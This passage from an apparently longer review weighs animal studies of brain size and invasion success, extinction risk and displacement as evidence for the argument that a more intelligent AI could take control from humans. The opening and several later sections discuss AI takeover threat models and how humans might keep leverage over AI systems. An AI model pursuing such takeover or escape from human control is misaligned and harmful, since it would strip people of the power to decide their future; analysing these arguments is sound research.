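Parasites that alter their hosts' behaviour are harder to classify. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* infects carpenter ants in tropical forests. An infected ant leaves the nest, climbs a plant, bites into a leaf or twig and dies there. The fungus then grows a stalk out of the ant's body and scatters spores on the ground below. This is about as complete as power over an individual gets, and the fungus has no brain. However, the fungus can produce only this one outcome, which evolution shaped over a very long time, and the ant species survives. The fungus therefore lacks control if control has to be flexible. Otherwise, control doesn't require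 cognition, although greater cognition could still be one way to get it.

Human control also has gaps. Greenspoon and colleagues left black rats, brown rats and house mice out of their count of wild mammals because these animals live so densely in cities. People have cleared rats from islands, including South Georgia in the South Atlantic, but not from any continent. Humans have eradicated only two infectious diseases, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest. The first premise of the takeover argument, that humans dominate other animals, is thus much truer of gorillas and cows than of rats, and it would be false in many cases if it were extended to all living things.

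Rats have survived people's attempts to exterminate them, but they cannot control what people build or where. Humanity could be just as hard to eliminate and still lose control of its future to AI, so the survival of rats offers little reassurance about AI takeover.

Elimination is also a poor test of control because one species can wipe out another without gaining any wider power. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* counts driving other species extinct as part of how humans control the world. An essay in the magazine Noema objects that superior intelligence is not the main factor in whether one species wipes out another, and its authors know of no nonhuman species that has done this to a less intelligent one. The reverse has happened. Brown tree snakes, which people accidentally brought to Guam in the 1940s or early 1950s, wiped out most of the island's native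 forest birds, even though birds have much larger brains than reptiles of the same weight. The snakes did this by eating the birds, and it gave them no power to decide anything else. Humans contributed to the loss of around half of all large land mammal species between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, probably without anyone planning it.

### Whether one side's gain is the other's loss

AI Impacts quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who predicts conflict if two species both want to dominate the planet "and only one can have it". Whether only one species can be dominant depends on the kind of dominance.

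Abundance is not zero-sum. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) estimates that land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago, almost all of it wild. Mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, because farmers use fertiliser, fossil fuels and high-yielding crops to feed far more animals than wild land could. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that the prehistoric figures are much less certain than people assume, but the true total would have to be about nine times higher than estimated to change the conclusion. Wild mammals still declined by roughly 85%, so a growing total does not protect those who have no control over how it is divided.

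Control over a single decision is closer to zero-sum. If one party wants a valley to stay forest and another wants it flooded, at most one of them gets its way. But different parties can control different decisions, and a weaker party can regain control it has lost. AI Impacts gives the example of powerful countries, which arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and adds that most colonised countries eventually became independent.

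Control can also be mutual. If two parties can each withhold something the other needs, each has some power over what the other does. Being needed doesn't by itself give a party this power. Humans would starve without their crops, but crops can't choose to withhold food, whereas the people who run power stations and chip factories could refuse to supply an AI system.

### Which kind the takeover argument needs

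The takeover argument requires dominance in the sense of control, because it concludes that humans would lose the power to decide their own future. AI systems could become extremely numerous, or last for centuries, without that happening.

Biologists have no standard measure of control over other species. The nearest substitute is displacement, because it involves two species with competing needs, one of which loses. But displacement and control don't always occur together. The Panamanian mosquitoes displaced a rival but had no other control over it, and people control cattle while making them more numerous. A finding that more intelligent species tend to displace less intelligent ones would therefore support the general claim behind the argument, but would not settle it.

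Most of the animal studies measure establishment and persistence. These are further from control but still relevant to it, because a species has to survive in a place before it can control anything there. If larger brains help animals settle and survive, cognitive capacity helps meet a precondition for control, though krill, rats and horseshoe crabs meet it with small brains.

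## Do larger-brained species colonise new places more successfully?

An animal that arrives in a new place may have to eat unfamiliar food, avoid unfamiliar predators and cope with a different climate. Many biologists expect species with larger brains to manage this better. This is part of the cognitive buffer hypothesis, the idea that larger brains help animals survive change by letting them adjust their behaviour.

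*Behavioural flexibility predicts invasion success in birds introduced to New Zealand* (Sol and Lefebvre, 2000), the first test, compared bird species that established themselves after people released them there with those that failed. The successful species had larger brains for their body size and more recorded feeding innovations, according to the review *Can Cognitive Ability Give Invasive Species the Means to Succeed?* (Szabo, Damas-Moreira and Whiting, 2020). The number of birds released, migration habits and whether chicks stay in the nest after hatching also made a difference.

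### The global test on birds

Daniel Sol, Richard Duncan and colleagues then took the question beyond New Zealand in *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (2005). They collected 645 introductions of 195 bird species, of which about 38% had succeeded. Their model was a logistic regression, which predicts the probability p that an introduction succeeds:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a + b × (relative brain size) + c × (release size) + d × (habitat generalism) + region + relatedness

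Habitat generalism is the number of habitat types a species uses. The region term accounts for some parts of the world being easier to settle than others, and the relatedness term corrects for shared ancestry. All three named influences raised the chance of success.

| Influence | Coefficient | F |
|---|---|---|
| Release size | 0.973 | 52.83 |
| Habitat generalism | 0.625 | 18.28 |
| Relative brain size | 0.526 | 8.08 |

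A coefficient gives the change in the left-hand side of the equation for a one-unit increase in an influence. Brain size and release size are measured in different units, so their coefficients don't show which influence is stronger. F is the coefficient divided by its standard error, squared, and it measures how clearly an effect differs from zero. The evidence for an effect is stronger for release size, whose F is more than six times that of brain size.

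Part of this gap comes from the kind of data available. Release size varies between introductions, so all 645 introductions help to estimate its effect. Average brain size is the same each time a species is introduced, so the useful sample for estimating its effect is at most 195 species, many of them related. The F value also implies a standard error of about 0.19 for the brain coefficient, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.16 to 0.89. Larger brains probably did help, but the strength of the effect is uncertain by a factor of five.

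The correlation does not show that cognition was responsible. Large-brained birds might have succeeded because they live longer. To check, the team used path analysis, in which researchers draw the possible causal routes as arrows and estimate the strength of each arrow while holding the others fixed. Multiplying the strengths along a route gives its total effect. With made-up numbers, if brain size raises innovation by 0.6 and innovation raises success by 0.5, then brain size raises success by 0.3 through innovation. Any remaining association between brain size and success must come from other routes.

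In the 2005 analysis, brain size affected success mostly through innovation, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts, but the path analysis covered only 14 bird families. It also requires brain size and innovation to be related among introduced birds, and in the later sample of 144 such species they were practically unrelated. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is safer to treat brain size and innovation as separate predictors of success than as two steps in one causal chain.

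### Mammals, reptiles and amphibians

The result for mammals is similar. In *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008) studied 446 introductions of 66 species. The animals established themselves in 343 of them. The researchers calculated relative brain size within each order, so they compared rodents with rodents and carnivores with carnivores. Species with larger relative brains succeeded more often. Absolute brain mass and body mass made no difference, and neither fecundity nor mating system had a clear effect.

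The gap in predictive strength between release size and brain size was also much narrower than in birds, with F values of 15.62 and 9.15. The relationship between brain size and success barely remained statistically significant (P = 0.045; the conventional cutoff is 0.05) when the team left out species with a single introduction and the deer genus *Cervus*, which people have introduced more often than any other.

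The mammal coefficient for relative brain size, 1.938, gives a rough estimate of how much a larger brain raises the chance of success. The 343 successes and 103 failures give average odds of 3.3 to 1, or a 77% chance. If the brain measure uses base-10 logarithms, a species whose brain is 50% larger than expected has a residual of log₁₀(1.5) = 0.18. Its odds are then e^(1.938 × 0.18) = 1.4 times as high, which raises its chance of success to 82%. With natural logarithms, the chance rises to 88%. Either increase would be a worthwhile advantage, but most mammals with ordinary brains also succeeded.

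Some mammals have even settled in the wild after their brains shrank. Domestic pigs have smaller brains than wild boar, and feral pigs on the Galápagos Islands have brains 30% smaller than wild boar's, relative to body size. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* reports that Australia's feral pigs have not regained the brain size of wild boar after about 200 years in a demanding new environment.

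Reptiles and amphibians are a harder test of whether the pattern is general, because their forebrains are small and most biologists consider their behaviour less flexible. Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, examined 561 introductions of 72 species. They controlled for how many times people had tried to introduce a species to a place, but not for how many animals were released each time. Species with larger brains for their body size tended to succeed more often in six of the world's seven biogeographic regions.

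That count makes the evidence look more uniform than it is. In three of the six regions, the margin of error included zero, and in two of those three, the records contained only one or two failures, leaving almost nothing to compare. The support is clear in North America, Central and South America, and the region made up of Europe, North Africa and northern Asia. In Australasia, smaller-brained species did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food there may be too scarce to support an organ that uses so much energy, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

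They also compared 16 families and found that those with larger relative brains were better at establishing themselves. But they doubt that cognition fully explains this. A larger brain may also bring sharper senses or better coordination, and a lizard could benefit from either without being any better at learning.

### Where brain size made no difference

Fish do not fit the pattern. In *Parental investment and fecundity, but not brain size* (2007), John Drake found no effect of relative brain size on the success of 133 introductions of 17 species, according to Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species*. A simpler dataset of 39 species gave the same result. Fish that care for their young, by bearing them live or guarding their eggs, did better than those that leave their eggs unguarded, according to the University of Georgia's *Ecologist unlocks more of the mystery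 surrounding invasive species*. Fish that produce more eggs did worse.

Drake's samples were small. Even if every species counted as an independent observation, a sample of 17 species would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it were about 0.63 or stronger. With 39 species, the threshold is about 0.44. The fish result is therefore good evidence against a strong effect of brain size, but only weak evidence against a modest one like that in birds.

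Parrots in the United States are another exception. By 2023, birdwatchers had recorded 73 introduced parrot species in the contiguous states, about a third of which had breeding populations. Dickinson, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success*, tested whether the breeding species had larger brains relative to body size and found no evidence that they did (p = 0.341). For a 100 g parrot, the fitted lines for breeding and non-breeding species both predict a 3.3 g brain. Only the time since a species' first introduction made a significant difference (p = 0.002).

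Dickinson and colleagues call their model "cursory" because it leaves out the number of birds that escaped, the local temperature and the rate of reproduction. Time since introduction may partly reflect the number of escapes, because a species that has been in the pet trade for longer has had more chances to escape. Nearly all parrots also have large brains for their size, so a comparison among parrots cannot show whether a parrot's brain gives it an advantage over a bird with a relatively smaller brain, such as a quail.

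All these studies use brains as a proxy for cognition. In *Does Invasion Success Reflect Superior Cognitive Ability?*, Bezzina, Amiel and Shine (2014) instead tested learning directly in two small Australian skinks that live side by side in the suburbs of Sydney. They considered the species an ideal pair because only the delicate skink has settled outside its native range, in Hawaii, New Zealand and Lord Howe Island, although border inspectors in New Zealand have intercepted both the delicate skink and the garden skink in cargo.

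The team put 16 lizards of each species in a Y-shaped maze once a day for 15 days. A cricket was always in the same arm, which was marked by colour and pattern. Both species got faster at reaching the cricket, and the garden skink, which has not spread, was always quicker. But neither species learned which arm to take, as the lizards chose the wrong one as often at the end as at the beginning. They got faster only because they spent less time motionless. Once the team accounted for that time, the difference in speed between the species disappeared.

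The experiment neither supports nor refutes the idea that the delicate skink spread because it learns better, since no skinks learned the task and their learning speeds could not be compared. Szabo and colleagues note that delicate skinks did learn in a similar maze, where they used colour to find a safe refuge from a simulated attack. Earlier work found that they explore more than garden skinks, so temperament may explain their spread better than learning does.

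Other direct comparisons reviewed by Szabo and colleagues had mixed results. Invasive green crabs learned to find a buried mussel faster than native blue crabs did. When researchers offered food in transparent containers to seven bird species in Australia, two notorious invaders, the common myna and the European starling, did very well, but the native Australian raven did best. Fruit flies from a population introduced to Chile were no better than European flies at learning where to lay their eggs, though they laid more eggs. Szabo and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet directly shown that cognition affects invasion success through survival and breeding.

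### Numbers and places

The number of animals released predicts whether a species establishes itself more dependably than any measure of cognition. Moulton and Cropper (2019) analysed a global set of bird introductions and reported that founding population size made no difference, but Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the same data in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, traced that result to flawed statistics and found a strong positive effect. The number released seems to matter most between about 10 and 100 animals, according to *Genomic Reconstruction of the Successful Establishment of a Feralized Bovine Population*.

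Arriving in large numbers and having large brains probably help a species in different ways. A new population can die out because deaths exceed births, or because of bad luck while it is small. Large numbers protect against bad luck. If four animals arrive and each is equally likely to be male or female, the chance that all are the same sex is one in eight, compared with about one in 500 for ten animals. Larger groups also suffer less from inbreeding. Having many copies might similarly protect an AI system against bad luck.

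If deaths exceed births, releasing more animals only delays extinction. A population that starts with N₀ animals and multiplies by g each year has an expected size of N₀ × gᵗ after t years. When g is 0.8, the expected size falls to one after about 10 years if the population starts with ten animals, and after about 21 years if it starts with a hundred. Flexible behaviour could in principle raise g above 1, for instance by leading the animals to a new food. Sol and colleagues add that it could reduce the risk from bad luck by keeping more adults alive. These effects may explain why brain size still predicts success after researchers control for release size.

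Bird researchers now have far more data than they did in 2005. *The global avian invasions atlas, a database of alien bird distributions worldwide* (Dyer, Redding and Blackburn, 2017) compiles 27,723 records of 971 introduced species, reaching back to 6000 BCE. The atlas adds to the debate mainly by letting researchers weigh a species' traits against the conditions where it arrived.

*Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* compared innovation counts, rather than brain size, with competing explanations for invasion success in 247 species. Daiping Wang and Xuan Liu took those explanations from the strongest influences in an earlier global analysis by David Redding and colleagues. Release size again had the largest t-value (3.6), followed by innovation (3.1) and the difference between a bird's native and new environments (−2.1). Birds did worse in less familiar conditions. Habitat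 generalism, brood size and the number of other alien groups already present had no clear effect.

The squared t values, which are comparable with the F values above, are about 13 for release size and 10 for innovation. This gap is much smaller than the one between release size and brain size in 2005. One reason may be that each species counted only once in this analysis, so release size no longer had the advantage of more data points. Inventing a new way to get food was also a better predictor than trying a new food, which fits the laboratory finding that only technical innovations are associated with problem-solving ability.

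The new data have weaknesses too. About 81% of the introductions in them succeeded, compared with 38% in the 2005 data, which may mean that many failures went unrecorded. A species' innovation count, unlike its brain size, can also be a result of its success. Ornithologists have more chances to see unusual behaviour in a bird that lives in forty countries than in one that failed everywhere it was introduced.

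*The Global Distribution and Drivers of Alien Bird Species Richness* finds that the number of alien bird species in a place depends most strongly on how many species people introduced there. European colonists, mainly British, largely determined which birds went where in the early period, and growing trade has driven some of the more recent movement. The local environment also matters, and places with many native species tend to have many alien ones.

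### Islands that birds reached on their own

If large brains help birds that people release, they might also help birds that fly or drift to remote islands. Sayol, Downing and colleagues (2018), in *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands*, compared 110 species found only on oceanic islands with 1,821 others. The island birds had larger brains for their body size, even when the team compared each one with its closest mainland relative. Famous tool users such as the New Caledonian crow and the woodpecker finch of the Galápagos are island birds.

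But the larger brains seem to have evolved after the birds arrived. Families with larger relative brains were no more likely to include island species. Small-brained pigeons and rails commonly colonise islands, as do large-brained crows and parrots. In a reconstruction of ancestral brain sizes from the family tree, the ancestors of island colonists had brains of about the same relative size as other mainland birds (a difference of 0.019, with a range of −0.03 to 0.065), while the colonists' descendants had larger ones (a difference of 0.059, with a range of −0.003 to 0.12).

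In the best-fitting causal model, islands favoured larger brains because conditions there vary more from year to year and birds cannot easily leave when food runs short. Island birds also develop more slowly, which gives a large brain time to grow. The island evidence therefore gives the cognitive buffer hypothesis some support as an explanation of what happens to birds after they colonise, but not of which species colonise successfully.

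This need not contradict the results for introduced birds, because natural colonisation differs from a release in several ways. People carry introduced animals over the hardest part of the journey, whereas a bird that colonises an island by itself must first cross the sea, where endurance and a following wind matter more than problem-solving. People also often release dozens of animals at once, while natural arrivals may come in ones and twos and die out through bad luck, however clever they are. Most introduced mammals also start out in habitats that people have altered.

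Repeated arrivals over a long period can also hide a large-brained species' advantage. Suppose a small-brained bird has a 1% chance of settling on an island each time it arrives, and a large-brained bird has a 2% chance. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance per attempt. After ten attempts, the probabilities are about 10% and 18%. After 500 attempts, which is not many over a million years, both are above 99%, so the record of which species settled would show almost no difference. Researchers can calculate the success rate per attempt for introductions but not for natural arrivals, because failed ones leave no trace.

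Brains do not always grow larger on islands either. Gavriilidi, De Meester and colleagues (2022), in *How to behave when marooned*, call the evidence on island life and cognition "very mixed". The extinct dwarf hippos of Madagascar had smaller brains than their body size would predict, and so did the cave goats of the Balearic Islands. One analysis concluded that the relative brain size of the dwarf elephant of Sicily and Malta had fallen, and another that it was high. In 2025, *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox* reported that the foxes of California's Channel Islands, except those on San Nicolas, had modestly larger brains relative to body size than their mainland relatives.

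### Moving into cities

Cities are new environments that animals can reach without crossing an ocean. In *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size* (2011), Martina Carrete and José Tella studied 42 bird species around a recently founded South American city, where the birds had had little time to adapt. They drove towards birds in the countryside and measured how close the car came before each one fled. The species that succeeded in the city were those whose members differed most in how afraid they were. Carrete and Tella had instead expected that the tamest species might have moved in.

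Larger-brained species were more common in the city as well, but only because their members varied more. Once the researchers accounted for that variation, brain size no longer explained how common a species was (P = 0.86), though only 21 species had data on both. Individual burrowing owls in the same area were very consistent in how soon they fled, so the city birds were probably tame from the start and had not learned to tolerate people. If so, brain size can predict success in a new environment even where learning contributes little. The reason members of larger-brained species vary more is unknown.

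Fanelli, Bonier and Martin (2026), in *Ecological and life history traits predict urban tolerance in North American birds*, analysed 431 species and found that those that tolerate cities live longer, weigh less, migrate less and experience a wider range of rainfall. They did not test brain size, but they note that earlier studies disagree about whether it predicts urban tolerance, perhaps because those studies cover different regions and measure tolerance differently. The lifespan result is a reason to control for lifespan when studying brain size and urban tolerance.

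Johnson-Ulrich and Forss (2025), in *How cognitively demanding is the urban niche?*, argue that cities are easy places to live for some large-brained animals, because food is plentiful for species that already have the cognitive abilities to get it. On this view, cognition helps animals enter cities, but city life does not make them smarter. *Behavioral flexibility and its drivers in semi-urban vervet monkeys* (2026) likewise finds it unclear whether cities favour better cognition or animals merely use behaviour they already have. London's foxes may have smaller braincases than rural foxes, according to *Adaptation in the Alleyways*, although the urban and rural samples were not cleanly separated.

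*Behavioral convergence under urbanization* (2026), by contrast, reports that the house mouse subspecies that have lived with people longest are better at extracting food from test devices. But the clearest differences between urban and rural animals are in temperament. *Global meta‐analysis reveals urban‐associated behavioural differences among wild populations* (2026) finds that urban populations are on average bolder and more aggressive, but it is uncertain whether they differ in exploration.

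### Why establishing is not displacing

Researchers count an introduction as successful if the population lasts, whether or not native species decline, so the correlations above don't show that larger-brained newcomers displace smaller-brained residents. The newcomers may eat a food that residents don't use, like the gut bacteria in the sorbitol experiment, or live in streets and gardens that few native species can tolerate. About 25 parrot species now breed in the contiguous United States, yet Dickinson and colleagues describe their effects on native birds as minor so far.

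Controlling other species takes more than colonising a new place. People caught the introduced animals, chose where to take them and decided how many to release, and these decisions affected the animals' success at least as much as anything about their brains. Monk parakeets, among the most frequently recorded parrots in the United States, build communal nests that can damage buildings and power lines, but people still decide whether to remove the nests.

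## Do larger-brained species resist extinction better?

The cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts that established populations of larger-brained species are less likely to die out, because larger brains make behaviour more flexible. In Shark Bay, Western Australia, for example, bottlenose dolphins that use sponges as foraging tools were more likely to survive a marine heatwave than dolphins that do not. But many parrots, primates and whales are highly endangered, even though they are among the most flexible animals.

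Extinction records measure persistence, not control, but they do bear on how much cognitive capacity helps a species when something more capable threatens it.

### Birds that innovate

The largest test on living species used counts of innovations instead of brain size. A team of biologists compared more than 3,800 reports of new feeding behaviour in birds with the Red List, on which the International Union for Conservation of Nature grades species' extinction risk from "least concern" to "critically endangered". Among 8,641 bird species, those with at least one recorded innovation were at lower risk than those with none, and among the 1,248 innovative species, a higher innovation rate went with lower risk. Innovative species were also more likely to have stable or growing populations. The team corrected for shared ancestry and controlled for body mass, generation length, diet, habitat, migration,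 island life and presence in cities.

As with introduced birds, a high innovation count could be an effect of a species' success instead of a cause. The researchers controlled for the number of papers on each species, and most of their results held when they left out species with ten papers or fewer. These checks only partly solve the problem, because a bird can attract many papers by being endangered. The finding on population trends is more convincing, since common birds can be declining and rare ones recovering.

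It is less clear that problem-solving explains the benefit. In the laboratory comparison of 15 passerine species, problem-solving ability correlated only with technical innovations. If that ability protected birds from extinction, technical innovators should be safer than birds that had only tried a new food. But both kinds of innovation were associated with similar reductions in risk, so a willingness to eat unfamiliar things may be enough.

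The team also asked which threats innovation helps against. Of the 2,593 species that faced habitat destruction, overexploitation (such as hunting and trapping) or invasive species, 1,406 faced at least two, which made the effects hard to separate. The researchers therefore compared species exposed to each threat with species not exposed to it. Innovation lowered extinction risk more for birds losing their habitat than for other birds, as expected if innovation protects against habitat destruction. The comparison showed no such protection against overexploitation or invasive species.

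This makes sense for a measure based on feeding. A bird that can eat new foods may cope when people clear the forest where it fed, but a new diet won't protect it from hunters. Innovations in hiding or escaping might, but the database does not include them. The results for brain size could also differ, because innovation rate and brain size aren't always correlated in birds.

### Mammals with large brains

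Among living mammals, species with larger brains for their body size seem to face a higher risk of extinction. Eric Abelson's *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* (2016) reported this pattern and found it strongest in small species. Abelson measured 1,679 specimens of 160 species from the Americas and analysed a second dataset of more than 600 species worldwide, according to *Big-brained mammals more likely to go extinct, study says* (2016). *Mostly the Big-Brained Survive*, an undated Scientific American article, instead describes his work as linking larger brains to lower risk in small mammals, so the pattern may depend heavily on the data.

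Some of the correlation may come from where the animals live. The species with the largest relative brain in the sample was the Cozumel raccoon, which is critically endangered and lives on one Mexican island, according to Live Science's *Big-Brained Mammals at Greatest Risk of Extinction*. The article also cites the Channel Island fox, which has a larger brain for its body than its mainland relatives. Small ranges raise extinction risk. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* identifies range size and the variety of habitats a species uses as the most robust predictors of risk among species found only on islands. If living on an island tends to increase relative brain size and also puts species at risk, brain size and extinction risk will correlate even if large brains do no harm.

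In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) used path analysis on 474 mammal species to compare 36 possible causal diagrams of how brain size, body size, reproduction and population density affect extinction risk. In the diagrams that fitted best, larger brains lengthened gestation and delayed weaning, and both raised the risk. Larger brains were also associated with smaller litters, but litter size had no separate link to risk in the main result.

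Slow breeding matters because a population has to replace the animals it loses. Suppose hunters kill 10% of each of two species every year. Without hunting, one could grow by at most 5% a year and the other by 40%. The first shrinks to about a third of its original size in 20 years, while the second easily makes up its losses.

To check the result, the team also fitted a regression that treats the Red List grades as ordered categories. A positive estimate means higher extinction risk.

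| Trait | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Population density | −0.57 | −0.92 to −0.28 |
| Gestation length | 0.49 | 0.08 to 1.05 |
| Weaning age | 0.51 | 0.16 to 0.81 |
| Brain mass | 0.41 | −1.07 to 2.11 |
| Body mass | −0.23 | −1.51 to 1.14 |

Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that brain size directly raises or lowers extinction risk. Their results show fairly well that large-brained mammals are more vulnerable because they breed slowly. Any direct benefit of large brains was too small or too uncertain to detect, but the estimated range for the effect of brain mass is wide enough to include a substantial one.

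A conservationist who wants to know which species are in danger needs the total effect of a large brain, including its effect through slow breeding. The direct effect is the relevant one for the takeover argument, which is about what cognitive capacity does by itself.

The link between larger brains and fewer offspring may also explain why birds and mammals differ. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues note that large brains apparently do not raise extinction risk in birds. In species whose chicks hatch helpless, fathers or other helpers often share the work of feeding them, so a large brain need not mean fewer young. Mammals may face another disadvantage. Those with larger brains tend to live at lower densities, according to the British Ecological Society's *Survival of the thickest*, so a range of the same size holds fewer of them.

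The threats differed as well. Of the 474 mammals, 228 faced hunting or other direct exploitation, usually along with habitat loss. Only 40 faced habitat loss without exploitation, and just 11 of those were threatened with extinction. In the exploited group, long gestation and late weaning were again associated with higher risk. In the group of 40, no trait had a clear effect, but the sample was too small to detect any but a very strong effect. The study therefore barely tests habitat loss alone, the threat against which innovation seems to help birds.

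Primates did worse than other mammals. Among the 94 primate species, those with larger brains had a higher risk of extinction even after the team accounted for gestation, weaning and population density. The remaining effect may not come from the brain itself, because the analysis did not include range size or hunting intensity, and large-brained primates may have smaller ranges and be hunted more. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that being among the cleverest animals on Earth gives a species much protection from people.

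### Separating the brain from the body

*Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* (Asanbe, 2026) analysed 314 species and found that brain mass predicted risk more consistently than any other trait across threats such as farming, hunting and climate change. This does not strongly support the claim that large brains raise extinction risk, because the study used the logarithm of total brain mass, which mostly reflects body size, and not relative brain size.

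Total brain mass can still work if body mass is in the same equation. Suppose that

risk score = a + b × log(brain mass) + c × log(body mass)

and that a typical mammal's brain follows a line with slope s:

log(brain mass) = k + s × log(body mass) + relative brain size.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

risk score = (a + b × k) + b × (relative brain size) + (c + b × s) × log(body mass).

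The coefficient b is therefore the effect of relative brain size, exactly as if the researcher had calculated residuals first. If the equation omits body mass, b also partly reflects body size.

It is hard to tell which of these Asanbe did. The study excluded combinations of traits with a variance inflation factor above 2. This factor is 1 ÷ (1 − R²), where R² is the share of one trait's variation that the other traits account for, so a factor above 2 means that share is more than half. In a sample of 341 large and medium-sized mammals, body mass alone accounted for 86% of the variation in brain size, which gives a factor of about 7. Applied strictly, the rule would almost certainly have excluded any combination that included both brain mass and body mass.

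Yet Asanbe reports that overall risk rises with brain mass and falls with body mass, then says elsewhere that body mass was significant only for farming. In discussing farming, Asanbe also misreads a negative coefficient as meaning that larger animals are at higher risk, when it means they are at lower risk. Until someone reanalyses the data with relative brain size, the Nigerian result adds little to the global ones. It may show mainly that big, slow-breeding mammals are at greater risk.

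### The large mammals of the last ice age

The sample of 341 mammals comes from a study that reached the opposite conclusion about past extinctions. Many of the world's largest land animals died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, as the climate changed and humans spread to new continents. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 50 of the extinct species with 291 that are still alive. Brains do not fossilise, so the team measured the space inside the skull instead.

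The survivors had larger brains for their body size, but how much larger depended on the comparison.

| Comparison | Survivors' brains larger by |
|---|---|
| All species together | 83% |
| Allowing for differences between orders | 53% |
| Correcting for shared ancestry | 14% |

The first figure compares, for example, a living carnivore with an extinct ground sloth of the same weight. Sloths, the giant marsupials of Australia and the armadillo-like glyptodonts had small brains for their size, and nearly all the large members of these groups died out. The second figure adjusts for the typical brain size of each order, so the overall difference between sloths and carnivores no longer affects the result. The third also adjusts for relationships within orders, which brings it closer to comparing each extinct species with its nearest surviving relatives.

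Most of the 83% therefore comes from differences between major groups of mammals, which differed in much more than brain size. The giant sloths and marsupials lived in South America and Australia, where animals had no experience of human hunters. Elephants had larger brains, but they survived in Africa and Asia, where their ancestors had lived alongside humans and earlier human relatives for a very long time. Either brain size or this long exposure to humans could explain which groups survived.

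The 14% figure is better evidence because it is harder to explain by something a whole order shares. It may not be the true effect, because if large brains helped entire orders survive, correcting for ancestry also removes part of that benefit. With only ten orders in the sample, the data cannot show whether brains or something else made some orders survive better than others.

Dembitzer and colleagues also tried to predict which species died out from brain size and body mass together. On logarithmic scales, the slope was −10.73 for brain size and +10.49 for body mass, compared with +3.74 for body mass alone. The larger body-mass slope describes how extinction risk changes when body mass increases and brain size stays the same, which seldom happens in nature. It therefore doesn't mean that body mass is nearly three times as dangerous as it first seemed.

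The equations from the Nigerian example make the result easier to interpret. If the typical slope of brain size on body mass is 0.7, the effect of body mass with relative brain size held fixed is 10.49 − 10.73 × 0.7, or about 3.0, which is close to the original 3.74. The effect of relative brain size is still −10.73. If the slopes are in log-odds, as is usual for such models, a brain 14% larger than expected would cut the odds of extinction by nearly half.

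Opposite slopes of almost equal size are nonetheless a warning sign. When two traits rise and fall together, researchers can separate their effects only through the few species that break the pattern, and small errors in the data for those species can shift the two slopes in opposite directions. Body mass is a likely source of such errors here, because researchers can weigh living animals but must estimate the mass of extinct ones from their bones. An overestimate makes an extinct animal seem both heavier and smaller-brained for its size than it was. With a slope of 0.7, overestimating the extinct species' body mass by about 21% would produce the whole 14% difference.

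There is no particular reason to think the estimates are wrong in that direction. Adding brain size also improved the predictions in every version of the model that Dembitzer and colleagues tried. Most likely, larger brains helped somewhat but body size mattered more, as they say themselves.

### Carnivores before and after humans

Another study by Abelson, described in the University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, covers 224 carnivore species and much older extinctions, from 40 million to 12,000 years ago. Species with larger brains for their body size were much less likely to die out in any given period. The exception was the heaviest tenth of species, among which a larger brain made little difference.

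Carnivores today show the reverse. When Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues analysed 105 living species separately, larger brains were again associated with higher extinction risk, through longer gestation and later weaning. The difference between past and present is therefore not just a result of comparing past carnivores with all mammals today. Abelson attributes it to people, whose pressure on wildlife may overwhelm any advantage of a large brain. He says there is "no cognitive solution" for animals whose forest is being bulldozed.

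That pressure may have started long before modern humans. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) examined fossils of 88 carnivore species from the last four million years. All but nine are now extinct. Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. As their brains grew from less than 500 to around 1,500 cubic centimetres, the extinction rate of carnivores above 21 kg rose, while the rate for smaller carnivores stayed the same.

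The hominins could have harmed the carnivores without fighting them. They may have hunted the same prey, eaten unguarded carcasses or driven predators off their kills, perhaps with thorny branches. Any of these would have left less food for large predators, so the hominins would have displaced them through competition.

Forest loss fits the timing of the decline in large carnivores about as well as hominin brain growth does. Forest cover and brain size are so closely correlated (R² = 0.87) that researchers cannot separate their effects using fossils alone. Faurby and colleagues therefore looked at where large carnivores live in Africa today. Large carnivores make up a smaller share of carnivore species where people have a greater impact, while the effect of forest cover is small and changes direction depending on the statistical method. Past changes in climate and vegetation should have left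 the share of large carnivores nearly constant, but it fell steadily.

This is a good argument against climate and forest loss as the main cause, but a weaker argument that hominins were responsible. People today affect carnivores with farms, roads and guns, so their impact is weak evidence of what a hominin with a stone tool could do. Hominin brain size also rose throughout the period, so anything else that rose with it, such as hominin numbers, would also fit. If the team is right, large predators began losing out to a cleverer competitor millions of years before that competitor had anything like modern technology.

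### The extinction 66 million years ago

An asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about three-quarters of all species, including every dinosaur except some of the birds. The extinction offers rare evidence of what helps species survive when the whole environment collapses. According to Klotz's review of the research, survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or in water. Mammals that did not depend on trees did better than those that did.

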